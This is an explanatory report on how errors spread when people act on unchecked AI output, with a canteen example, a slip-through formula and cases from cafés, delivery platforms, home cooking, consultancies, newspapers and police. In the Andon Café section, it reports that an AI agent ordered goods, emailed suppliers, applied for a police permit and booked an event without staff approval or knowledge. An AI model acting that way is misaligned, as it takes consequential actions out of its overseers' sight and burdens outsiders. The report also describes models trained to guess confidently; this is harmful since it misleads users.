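# Unchecked use of routine AI outputs and how their errors spread

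## What acting on unchecked AI output means

A person acts on unchecked AI output when they use something an AI system wrote without first checking whether it is right. For example, a cook may follow a chatbot's recipe, or an office worker may send a letter that a chatbot drafted. Most of these tools use a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a huge body of text and uses them to produce new text. AI use is already common in cooking. Communications of the ACM's *AI in the Kitchen* describes chefs who ask ChatGPT for new dishes and kitchens that use AI to predict how much stock they will need.

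Most single uses of this kind matter little. The total harm from many of them depends on how often the output is wrong, how often and how well people check it, and how far a mistake spreads before someone stops it.

This report covers cases in which a person stands between an AI output and its effect. Some software operates without anyone in that position. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes systems that analyse data and make decisions with minimal human involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers AI agents, programs that may have permission to run code or start a payment themselves. If an agent places a canteen's stock order, no one reads the order before it reaches the supplier, so there is no reader who could have overlooked an error.

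A second distinction is between people who relied on an AI system and people who were deceived by someone using AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sets out criteria for sorting incident reports this way. The criteria include cases in which people trusted an AI system without adequate verification, and exclude cases in which a system simply made an error, as well as scams that use faked voices or videos. Unchecked use is slightly broader, because it also includes cases in which nobody checked and the output happened to be right.

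### A canteen menu from prompt to plate

In a hypothetical case, the manager of an office canteen that serves lunch to 200 people has a chatbot write next week's menu.

The manager types a prompt asking for five lunches for 200 people, with allergens marked and, for a few diners with kidney disease, the potassium in each portion. The manager forgets to mention that the kitchen has no smoker. Nobody else will see the prompt, so only the manager could notice the omission.

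The chatbot returns a one-page menu with dish names, allergen marks and potassium figures. The manager would notice pasta on two days running. Thursday's Thai green curry with tofu has no mark for crustaceans. Some ready-made curry pastes contain shrimp, but the menu doesn't show which paste the kitchen will use.

The chatbot then writes recipe cards from the menu, and the head cook reads them, including the quantities, steps and cooking times. Giovannbattista Califano, a food researcher at the University of Naples Federico II, told Communications of the ACM that AI recipes commonly have missing quantities, steps in the wrong order and ingredients that do not go together. An experienced cook would notice most of these errors, and would also notice that Tuesday's card begins with smoking the mackerel.

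The manager copies the quantities into a stock order. A storekeeper who remembers last month's deliveries might question 150 kilograms of rice for one lunch. The supplier sees the order form without the recipe and will probably deliver whatever the manager ordered.

A kitchen assistant preparing food opens a tub of curry paste. The Food Standards Agency's *Food allergy and intolerance advice for consumers* explains that UK law requires makers of prepacked food to emphasise 14 allergens in the ingredients, for instance in bold type. Crustaceans are one of them, so the word appears in bold on the tub, where the assistant could see it. But the recipe card gives no reason to read the label, and the assistant may never have seen the allergen marks on the menu.

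A server looking at a plate of green curry may not be able to tell which allergens it contains. The Food Standards Agency advises restaurants and cafés to have written allergen information available, as well as a conversation between server and customer. In this canteen, the written information is the chatbot's menu, so a server who looks up the curry for a worried diner will unknowingly repeat the chatbot's mistake.

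Only the diner is left to catch the error. Diners can tell that the rice is overcooked or the sauce bland, but one with a crustacean allergy who finds no allergen mark on the menu will eat the dish and learn of the error only from the reaction.

### Visible and hidden errors

The smoked mackerel is a visible error, one that the person acting on the output will probably notice while doing so, because the cook will go to light the smoker and find there isn't one. The missing crustacean mark is a hidden error, one that leaves no sign for the person acting on the output. A wrong potassium figure is also hidden, since the cook can make the dish perfectly without ever learning that the figure is false.

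The size of an error has little to do with whether people notice it. TechRadar's *Just Eat's AI put bacon and eggs in a glass of cola* draws the same contrast for AI-made food photographs, where anyone can spot the absurd picture in the title but customers easily overlook a missing topping or a dish of the wrong size. Noticing an error also depends on the person. A cook who has made green curry for years may think of shrimp paste at once and so see the error on Thursday's menu.

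Some errors fall between the two. *Losses that Cook* (2026), a technical paper on recipe generation, warns that generated recipes can cause harm "if followed blindly", with examples including missing allergens, unsafe handling and implausible times or temperatures. If a recipe's cooking time leaves chicken raw at the bone, the cook may or may not notice when cutting into it. Professional kitchens therefore treat cooking as a critical control point, a step at which staff can prevent or remove a food safety hazard and which they always check, here with a thermometer in the thickest part of the meat. A kitchen could also make comparing the label on the curry paste with the marks on the menu a step that staff always check.

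### From error rate to slip-through rate

Three quantities describe how mistakes get past people. The error rate, p, is the share of AI outputs that contain a mistake that matters for how the output is used. On a recipe card, for example, a missing allergen would count but a misspelt dish name would not. The checking rate, k, is the share of outputs that a person or system examines before anyone acts on them. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that are identified as wrong when checked.

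Suppose the canteen collects 200 recipe cards from its chatbot over a season, and 10 of them (5%) are wrong. The head cook reads 40% of all cards before use and so, on average, reads 4 of the wrong ones. The cook finds the mistake in half of those and removes those 2 cards. The kitchen cooks from the other 8, which are 4% of all the cards.

The same steps work for any values. A share p of the outputs is wrong, a share k of those gets a check, and the check catches a share d of what it covers, so checking removes p × k × d. What remains is the slip-through rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and acted on anyway:

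slip-through rate = p − p × k × d = p × (1 − k × d)

With the canteen's numbers, this is 0.05 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.04. If the cook read every card with the same care, 5 wrong cards would still get through.

The calculation assumes that the cook checks right and wrong cards equally often. In practice the cook will pick out cards that look odd, so visible errors will be checked more often than average and hidden ones less often. The slip-through rate also doesn't measure harm. It counts the mackerel and the curry as one wrong output each, although the curry mistake may put someone in hospital and the mackerel mistake causes only some grumbling in the kitchen.

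Researchers measure p with audits, which compare a sample of outputs with the correct answers. Evidence for k comes from surveys that ask people how often they check, and from usage records that show, for example, whether they opened a source before going on. The detection rate is hard to observe in ordinary work because people don't record the errors they miss, so experimenters plant known errors and count how many the participants find.

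*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, measures reliance slightly differently, using two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In a laboratory, where every participant is asked to review output, the second rate is close to d. In a busy office, where some people never check, the same measure would give k × d, and a low result could mean either that people didn't check or that they checked and missed the errors.

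The distinction matters because the second failure does occur. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that supports doctors' prescribing decisions, cites a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which participants had opened enough information to tell that the software was wrong but still made the error. A workplace that requires everyone to check will raise k but may not improve d.

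### What makes a use low-stakes

A use of AI output is low-stakes when a single error does little harm and can be corrected afterwards. Spoiling a tray of rice meets both conditions, because the rice is cheap and the kitchen can cook more. Deleting a photograph doesn't meet the second, because nobody can take the same photograph again, even if it cost nothing to take.

The canteen menu passes on both counts as far as taste goes. If Monday's soup is bland, some diners leave it, a few complain, and the manager drops it from the next menu.

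For allergens it fails on both. An extremely small amount can be enough to cause a reaction, according to the Food Standards Agency, which is why its advice to people cooking for an allergic guest is that taking the food off the plate is not enough. Heat does not rescue the dish either, since kitchen temperatures do not remove the allergenic potential of the proteins. The loss can be severe, and by the time anyone knows about it there is nothing left to correct. So "writing a menu" has no single level of stakes. One page from one chatbot holds some lines that the manager can safely leave to chance and others that the manager cannot, and they look alike. (Whether a check is worth the canteen's time is a separate question, which turns on costs.)

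The definition also applies to each error separately. If a canteen orders slightly too much rice every day, each mistake is low-stakes, but they may add up to a large bill by the end of the year.

### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way and separates this behavior from trust, which is a willingness to rely on a system. Overreliance may come from too much trust, but also from a slip or a wish to avoid responsibility for the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance wastes good advice, but the slip-through rate does not include that loss.

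Under this definition, failing to check AI output is different from overrelying on it. A manager who prints a correct menu without reading it has not overrelied, but a cook who studies Thursday's incorrect card for ten minutes and then approves it has.

Automation bias is one reason people overrely on AI. It is the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A cook makes an error of commission by taking chicken off the heat after eight minutes because the card gives that time, despite years of experience that suggest otherwise. A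 cook makes an error of omission by seeing allergen marks on three dishes and concluding that the fourth, unmarked dish is safe.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of automation bias and cites two findings from earlier reviews that bear on the formula. People are more likely to trust an automated system unduly when it is harder to verify that the system is performing correctly. Greater accuracy can also make automation bias more likely, because users stop scrutinising a system they have come to think of as reliable. The formula's three quantities are therefore not independent. Suppose a kitchen checks every card and finds nine errors in ten. At an error rate of 5%, its slip-through rate is 0.5%. If a better chatbot cuts the error rate to 2%, and the reassured staff then check only one card in five, as carefully as before, the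 slip-through rate rises to about 1.6%. These numbers are made up, and only evidence can show whether real workplaces relax this far, but a more accurate tool does not guarantee fewer uncaught mistakes.

### Why the mistakes read well

A language model's mistakes usually come in clean, confident prose, without the signs of doubt that a tired cook leaves on a handwritten card, such as a crossing-out or a question mark. This happens because of how developers train and test these models.

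*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns the distribution of language in a large collection of text. Models seldom make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model has little basis for getting the date right if it appeared once or never in the training text. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a model fresh from this stage should produce falsehoods on at least 20% of birthday facts.

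Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. They typically give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday, and only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training also often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones.

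Researchers disagree about how far developers can prevent such falsehoods. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them across all possible inputs. It also cites contrasting evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which developers might draw on.

To the canteen manager, a wrong potassium figure looks exactly like a right one. Polished output may make automation bias worse, and Warren and colleagues write that fluent text can convince people to accept errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* more cautiously calls the idea plausible and adds that none of the clinical studies it identified had tested it directly.

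A manager with doubts might ask a second chatbot to check the menu. This helps less if the two systems make correlated errors, which are mistakes that several AI systems, or many users of one system, make on the same cases. If the second chatbot also misses the shrimp in the curry paste, the canteen's checking rate rises without the error being caught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

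## Reported cases in kitchens, cafés and food delivery

### Andon Café in Stockholm

Since April 2026, an AI agent called Mona has managed Andon Café in Stockholm, where human baristas make the coffee and food. The café is run by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023 that gives AI agents real businesses to run and observes the results. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the company told the agent to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. The agent, which then ran on Google's Gemini model, arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also designed the menu, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*.

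The agent sent its orders straight to suppliers, apparently without anyone reading them first, so the baristas discovered most ordering mistakes only when the deliveries arrived.

The best-known mistake came in the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *5th May 2026*. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas knew their kitchen equally well both times, but they could stop only the oven idea, because they learned about the eggs after the café had bought them.

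The agent also ordered canned tomatoes because the fresh ones for the sandwiches were spoiling too fast, but canned tomatoes are no use in a fresh sandwich. Andon Labs puts the order at 22.5 kilograms, while the barista Kajetan Grzelczak told Euronews (2026) that it was 15 kilograms. AP reports that no dish on the menu used them. The baristas put the tomatoes on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame, in view of customers, along with 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk.

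AP reports that the agent sometimes ordered far too much bread and on other days missed the bakeries' daily deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. They noticed the missed orders at once, but by then no bakery would deliver that day. The café can use surplus napkins later, but it can't recover the sandwich sales lost to a missed bread order.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the ordering problems on the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once earlier orders drop out of that window, the agent has no record of having placed them. This would explain why it reordered things the café already had. It explains the eggs less well, because a complete record of past orders would not have shown that the kitchen lacked a stove.

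Some of the agent's mistakes took up the time of people outside the café, which the café's accounts don't record. Andon Labs says that the agent often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order it had got wrong. The agent also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had generated, although it had never seen the street, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a human operator should approve any outgoing action that affects others.

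Even so, the accounts look poor. AP reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. A reporter who visited in June for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) saw a wall screen showing that 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486 since 15 March. The two starting sums don't match, and they may count different things. Neither figure shows how much the agent's mistakes cost. AP notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs, and a new café with a human manager might also lose money in its first months.

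By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the business. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that the agent now double-checked stock down to the box. But most of the menu was unavailable on the day of the visit, and the agent had not ordered any cinnamon buns. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday by a driver who had no key or door code.

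The staff did have some influence. Grzelczak pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and the agent agreed to stop having them made ahead. He told Euronews, in remarks that Dagens PS repeats, that the agent was a surprisingly good boss and that he could add his own items to the menu. The baristas could correct a practice they saw every day, but they had much less chance of stopping a single order they didn't know about.

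In November the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded the takings. The Vietnamese site Kenh14 gives a second-hand account of a November visit in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). In that account, the barista Rubel Ali explained that the agent had stopped buying pastries and all other fresh food because unsold pastries had been thrown away over the summer. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left.

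If that account is right, this error was harder to catch from the records than the one with the eggs. Food waste fell to almost nothing, which looks like success to anyone tracking waste, and customers who leave without buying don't appear in a stock count or on a till receipt. Ali could see them leave but couldn't order the buns, so noticing the problem didn't help much.

### Starbucks' automated stock counts

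Starbucks employees saw the AI's counts while they could still compare them with the shelves. In September 2025 the chain introduced an app called Automated Counting in its North American stores. Workers scanned the shelves with a tablet, and the app counted milk and other drink ingredients such as syrups (Ellichipuram, 2026, *Starbucks withdraws AI inventory tool after errors*). Chief executive Brian Niccol had blamed product shortages for hurting sales, and the company hoped better counts would reduce the shortages.

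Starbucks's AI inventory app frequently miscounted and mislabelled items, according to Reuters reporter Waylon Cunningham. It confused similar types of milk or missed some entirely. Reuters described these faults in February 2026, and Starbucks withdrew the app in May, nine months after introducing it. The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in* quotes an internal memo telling staff to count milk and drink components the same way as other stock, which meant by hand.

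A miscount is harder to notice once the number reaches someone who can't see the shelf. Suppose an app meant to keep a store stocked records six cartons of oat milk as dairy milk. The barista holding the tablet can see both the cartons and the count, and could correct the error on the spot. A manager who later looks only at the totals sees a false shortage of oat milk and a false surplus of dairy milk. The manager may then order too much oat milk and too little dairy milk, causing the store to run out of dairy milk.

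Correcting the count also uses up the time that the app was supposed to save, because a barista who recounts every shelf after scanning it does both the automated count and the manual one. Skipping the recount is quicker but passes on any mistakes in the app's count.

The published reports don't include enough to compare the app's accuracy with that of employees. Tired employees also miscount milk at the end of a shift, and a fair comparison would need both error rates from the same shelves. When Starbucks confirmed the withdrawal, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made an operational decision to move to a single method of counting, and it did not attribute that decision to errors. The faults that Reuters reported are a likely reason, but a chain might also prefer one method for all its stock because that is simpler to teach.

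### The lawsuit over Pizza Hut's Dragontail system

Dragontail is a kitchen and delivery system that Pizza Hut's parent company, Yum Brands, bought in 2021. It connects a restaurant's kitchen screens and tills with the dispatch of outside delivery drivers, and uses AI to optimise deliveries, according to PPC Land's *Pizza Hut franchisee sues over AI that caused 100m in delivery chaos*. Chaac Pizza Northeast, a franchisee with 111 restaurants, has sued Pizza Hut over the system. Restaurant Business's *Franchisee files lawsuit against Pizza Hut over mandatory tech* reports Chaac's allegation that Dragontail disrupted its operations and caused losses of more than $100 million. No court finding supports that figure so far.

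Chaac had no drivers of its own and relied entirely on DoorDash for deliveries. According to Fortune (2026), Chaac claims in the lawsuit that under Dragontail the drivers began to delay accepting orders so that they could collect several at once, which left pizzas outside the oven for up to 15 minutes. Chaac also says that drivers could see the tips and passed over orders with small ones, that Pizza Hut didn't train restaurants properly, and that requests for support went unanswered. It claims to have been one of Pizza Hut's best operators on delivery times before the system arrived in New York in 2024.

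Pizza Hut told Restaurant Dive, a trade publication, that it would "respond through the appropriate legal channels", and declined to comment further. Yum's executives have publicly praised Dragontail for improving delivery efficiency and customer satisfaction. Both sides may be describing real results, since a dispatch system could work well in restaurants that employ their own drivers and badly in those that depend on drivers who choose which orders to take.

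For the same reason, the case is hard to count as an AI error. Even if every allegation is true, Dragontail may have estimated cooking and driving times correctly, and the delay may have come from how drivers responded to what they saw on their phones. A kitchen worker who checked every instruction on the screen might then have found no mistakes. Staff and customers would have noticed cold pizza within days. But Chaac says that Pizza Hut required the system, in which case its restaurants couldn't have responded by switching it off.

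### Just Eat's dish pictures

In October 2026 the delivery platform Just Eat apologised for AI-generated pictures on its menus in Britain and Ireland. It had been testing a tool that used a dish's name and description to make a picture when there was no photograph. According to IBTimes UK's *Bacon Floating in Cola and Chips Baked Into Muffins*, the tool was meant to help independent restaurants fill their listings without paying a photographer.

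Many of the mistakes began in the menu text. The picture for a Belfast café's bacon and egg soda, a sandwich made with Irish soda bread, showed bacon and egg in a glass of cola. One restaurant had misspelt plain garlic bread as "plane", and its picture showed an aeroplane made of bread. Regular customers would have understood both entries, so the owners had little reason to correct or explain them. The Journal's *JustEat apologises for AI-generated slop* describes a kebab whose menu description listed the ingredients of its flatbread. The picture showed those ingredients on a plate, with no kebab.

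After Just Eat published the pictures, customers found the mistakes and shared them on Reddit and Instagram. The shared pictures included tiger prawns shown as small tigers in a soup and a jacket potato shown as an actual jacket, both of which appear in indy100's *Just Eat's AI pics have gone viral for all the wrong reasons*. The company said it was removing inaccurate images and had paused the trial while it developed the tool further. Some of the odd pictures were still on menus after the apology, according to Eastern Eye's *Just Eat's AI menu blunders raise questions*.

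Just Eat also told The Journal that a person checks every AI image, yet the pictures that got through included scampi drawn as sushi, a mistake that few people who know scampi would miss. Just Eat hasn't explained how that happened. The reviewers may have looked at each picture for only a second or two, or checked the image quality but not whether the picture matched the dish's name. Somebody unfamiliar with Northern Irish breakfasts might also have taken a "bacon and egg soda" for a strange drink. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

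The restaurants were better placed to judge the pictures because their cooks know what the food looks like. Just Eat says that restaurants can opt out of the trial and upload their own photographs at any time, but this only helps owners who know about the pictures. Uber Eats, a rival platform, faced complaints about AI pictures in 2023. PetaPixel's *Uber Eats Allegedly AI-Generating Images of Food And Gettting Them Wrong* (2023) describes a phone call between a YouTuber and a Brooklyn pizzeria owner, who said that he had not approved the images on his menu and didn't know about AI. If the platform had asked him to approve each picture before it appeared, he could have caught the errors with little effort.

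Absurd pictures, such as the one of a jacket, are unlikely to mislead customers, so they mainly embarrass Just Eat and create work for whoever removes them. Plausible pictures can cost customers money. Creative Bloq's *Just Eat's AI apocalypse might be the most disastrous slop show yet* reports that some customers posted the picture beside the meal they received and complained that Just Eat had refused a refund. These are the customers' own accounts, and Creative Bloq doesn't say how many customers complained.

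Better image tools could make this worse. Michael Bortinger of Tastewise, a food data company, told TechRadar that an image model renders the average of everything labelled "burger", and that better tools only make the average more convincing. A tool that stops drawing aeroplanes still won't have information on how many slices of cheese a particular takeaway puts in its burger, so it might still get the number wrong, and that error would be harder to notice.

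### Two cases from home cooking

In a restaurant, several people handle a dish before it is served, but someone who cooks alone may be the only person who sees the chatbot's answer. The two best-known home cases both involve poisonous substances, but the users differed in how much they knew.

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered an app called Savey Meal-bot, which used a language model to create recipes from ingredients a customer typed in. Tess McClure reported in the Guardian (*Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create chlorine gas*, 2023) that the political commentator Liam Hehir entered water, bleach and ammonia. The app returned a recipe for a drink called "aromatic water mix". Press reports said the mixture would produce chlorine gas, but bleach and ammonia mainly give off chloramines, which are also toxic.

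Hehir entered these ingredients on purpose to see what the app would do, and other users tried similar things. He recognised the danger at once and posted the recipe online as a warning and a joke. The supermarket said that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately and it would keep improving the controls. The app carried a notice that no human had reviewed the recipes and that users must use their own judgement.

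The case therefore provides very little evidence of how often the app went wrong for people who entered ordinary ingredients such as carrots and leftover chicken. It does show that the app did not reliably separate food from cleaning products. The notice left all the checking to the customer, which works when the customer knows that the mixture is poisonous, as Hehir did because he chose it for that reason.

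In the second case, a 60-year-old man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk, reports that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and the man developed both. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

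The physicians never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know whether it told him to eat bromide, as many retellings claim. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what chloride could be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The physicians suggest that what the man had read about swapping chloride for bromide was probably about another purpose, such as cleaning.

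Nobody can tell whether the chatbot's answer was wrong without knowing what the man asked. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so the same answer could be correct for cleaning a pool and dangerous for seasoning soup. If he mentioned food, the chatbot made a serious error. If he asked only about chemistry, the error may have arisen when he applied the answer to food.

Cooking with bromide gave him no useful warning, because it is a white, salty-tasting powder and the harm built up over weeks. His symptoms also led him to suspect the neighbour instead of the bromide. The doctors identified the poisoning only after it had become severe enough to bring him to hospital. A pharmacist or dietitian could have stopped the plan in one short conversation before he bought the powder, but nothing in the plan required him to consult one.

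### An AI recipe that sold

The chain Dodo Pizza used ChatGPT to create a pizza for its restaurants in Dubai. Spartak Arutyunyan, its head of menu development there, told the BBC that the chatbot suggested a topping of shawarma chicken, grilled paneer cheese, the herb mix za'atar and tahini sauce. He said that as a chef he would never have combined these on a pizza, but the flavours were surprisingly good together. The pizza went on sale and was popular with customers.

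Arutyunyan's team had already rejected other suggestions from the chatbot, including a pizza with strawberries and pasta and another with blueberries and breakfast cereal. Many human brainstorming sessions also produce poor ideas alongside good ones. A trained cook read the list, and the chain sold only a recipe that he judged to taste good. Rejecting the cereal pizza took him a moment and used no ingredients.

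The staff at Andon Café had similar knowledge but could only use it later. A barista could have crossed 120 eggs off a draft order as quickly as Arutyunyan dismissed the strawberries. The comparison is limited because Dodo Pizza needed one good recipe and could take its time, while a café has to order bread every day before the bakery's deadline.

Tasting also catches only some kinds of error. It reveals whether paneer suits shawarma chicken, but not whether the menu omits the sesame in the tahini, so a kitchen that tastes every new dish would still have to check its allergens separately.

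### What case reports cannot show

None of these cases gives an error rate, because none includes the total number of outputs. If customers had posted 50 absurd pictures from Just Eat's trial, for example, that would be 5% of the total if the tool had made 1,000 pictures, but 0.05% if it had made 100,000. Just Eat has said that it works with tens of thousands of small restaurants on their food imagery, but this figure covers all kinds of pictures, including professional photographs. Measuring error rates for AI menus requires audits.

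Errors are also more likely to be reported if they are funny or frightening. People share a picture of a potato-print jacket because it makes others laugh. A customer whose burger arrives with one slice of cheese instead of two will probably eat it and forget about it, and one who never looked closely at the picture has nothing to report. The hidden error in the bromide poisoning case became public only after the man had a psychiatric emergency and doctors asked what he had been eating. People would seldom trace milder harm from a slightly wrong salt substitute or potassium figure back to a chatbot. Ordinary hidden errors are therefore the least likely to appear in case reports, however common they are.

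Retelling can distort the cases that do appear. The OECD's *AI System Failures Cause Major Losses for Starbucks and Pizza Hut* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", presents it as fact that Dragontail caused delays, cold food and $100 million in losses at Chaac's restaurants. Chaac alleges all of this in a lawsuit that Pizza Hut has yet to answer in court. A researcher who adds up losses from such summaries without reading the complaint would record one side's claim as an established loss.

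## Reported cases in offices, public bodies and travel

Several people usually handle an office document. One person looks something up, a colleague puts it in a report, a manager approves the report and a client publishes it. Any of them could catch a mistake, but each may assume that someone else has already checked. In the cases below, the AI output was a footnote, a book recommendation, a line about a football match or a citation to a court case, all of which look like clerical details.

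### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000 (about US$290,000), according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The department published Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, which cited works that do not exist. Deloitte later admitted using generative AI.

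Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article. The newspaper ran its first story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on Deloitte's report. Emails that DEWR later released show that a journalist sent the department a list of errors from "a welfare academic", including a book on the welfare agency Centrelink that Deloitte had attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. On 27 August the journalist also asked about court cases cited in the report, and DEWR forwarded the question to Deloitte the same day. Perhaps nobody at the department had looked the cases up, or perhaps it wanted to hear from the firm first.

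A corrected version went online on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend. RealKM's copy describes more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes, and a rewritten reference list. DEWR's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The corrected version also had mistakes, and DEWR replaced it on 3 February 2026, seven months after the date on the original.

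Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Staff on both sides also spent time answering questions and preparing new versions. Deloitte's correspondence with the Department of Finance shows that a second department had begun asking about the report by 25 August.

The firm had a review procedure, but in a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Deloitte didn't explain in the letter which steps the staff skipped. A manager may have approved the report without reading it, or read the argument and ignored the footnotes. Looking up a book title in a library catalogue takes about a minute, but few readers do so unless something seems wrong. Most people see an invented reference as evidence of careful work, though a specialist may know at once that a colleague never wrote the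 book.

Deloitte had found widespread problems with a system that penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Those findings may well be correct, but the false references gave readers a better reason to doubt them than typing mistakes would have.

### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books. Only five of them existed, according to WORLD's *Newspapers publish AI-generated recommendations of fake books*. The list credited real authors with books they had never written, such as *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende.

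The writer Marco Buscaglia used AI to research a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. He told the Associated Press, which Fortune cited, that he had not double-checked the results. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he said in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025). He supplied the list to King Features, a company that sells ready-made articles to newspapers, and King Features included it in a special section called "Heat Index".

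Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, told 404 Media in a follow-up quoted by Willison that nobody there had reviewed the section before the paper printed it. He said the company had historically not reviewed inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher. It relied on the supplier's reputation, which was no evidence that anyone had checked this particular list.

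On Tuesday 20 May, five days after the Inquirer printed the list and two days after the Sun-Times did, a reader posted a photograph of herself with the page. NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) reproduces her post, which begins "Yep" and confirms that the list is real, so other people had probably already raised doubts. Errors in a newspaper are likely to be discovered sooner than errors in a government report, because newspapers have many more readers, and some of them know Allende's novels.

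King Features fired Buscaglia. The newspapers removed the section from their digital editions and began checking it for other false material, according to AP's *Fictional fiction*, but they could not correct the copies already in people's homes. The mistake did readers little harm, since a fruitless search for *Tidewater* takes only a few minutes. A travel guide that recommended a nonexistent hot spring could do much more harm, because a family would notice the error only after paying for the journey and perhaps a hotel.

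Other errors in newspapers are harder for readers to notice. Willison reproduces a correction from the New York Times, which had attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. An accurate summary of a politician's views will sound like something he said, so a reader would need the original speech to find out that he didn't say it.

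### West Midlands Police and the invented match

Police in Birmingham put AI output into a document about whether football fans could come to the city for a match. Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, was due to play Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the Safety Advisory Group, which advises Birmingham City Council on safety at sports grounds, decided on police advice to ban the visiting fans. After a public outcry over the decision, the group agreed to reconsider on 24 October, and its chair asked West Midlands Police for a written report.

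The police wrote in that report that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs had not played each other. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the case for the Home Secretary. Cooke (2026) recounts in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

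Several people could have stopped the error. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The silver commander, who was in charge of the operational plan, prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The force's dedicated intelligence structure should have validated the material, but Cooke found that some of the material never went through it and that the officer leading intelligence had no part in the report.

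The Safety Advisory Group could also have caught the error. Its chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, criticises the group for not challenging the police enough. The group's members could reasonably expect the police to verify their own intelligence, but anyone could have looked up Maccabi's past matches.

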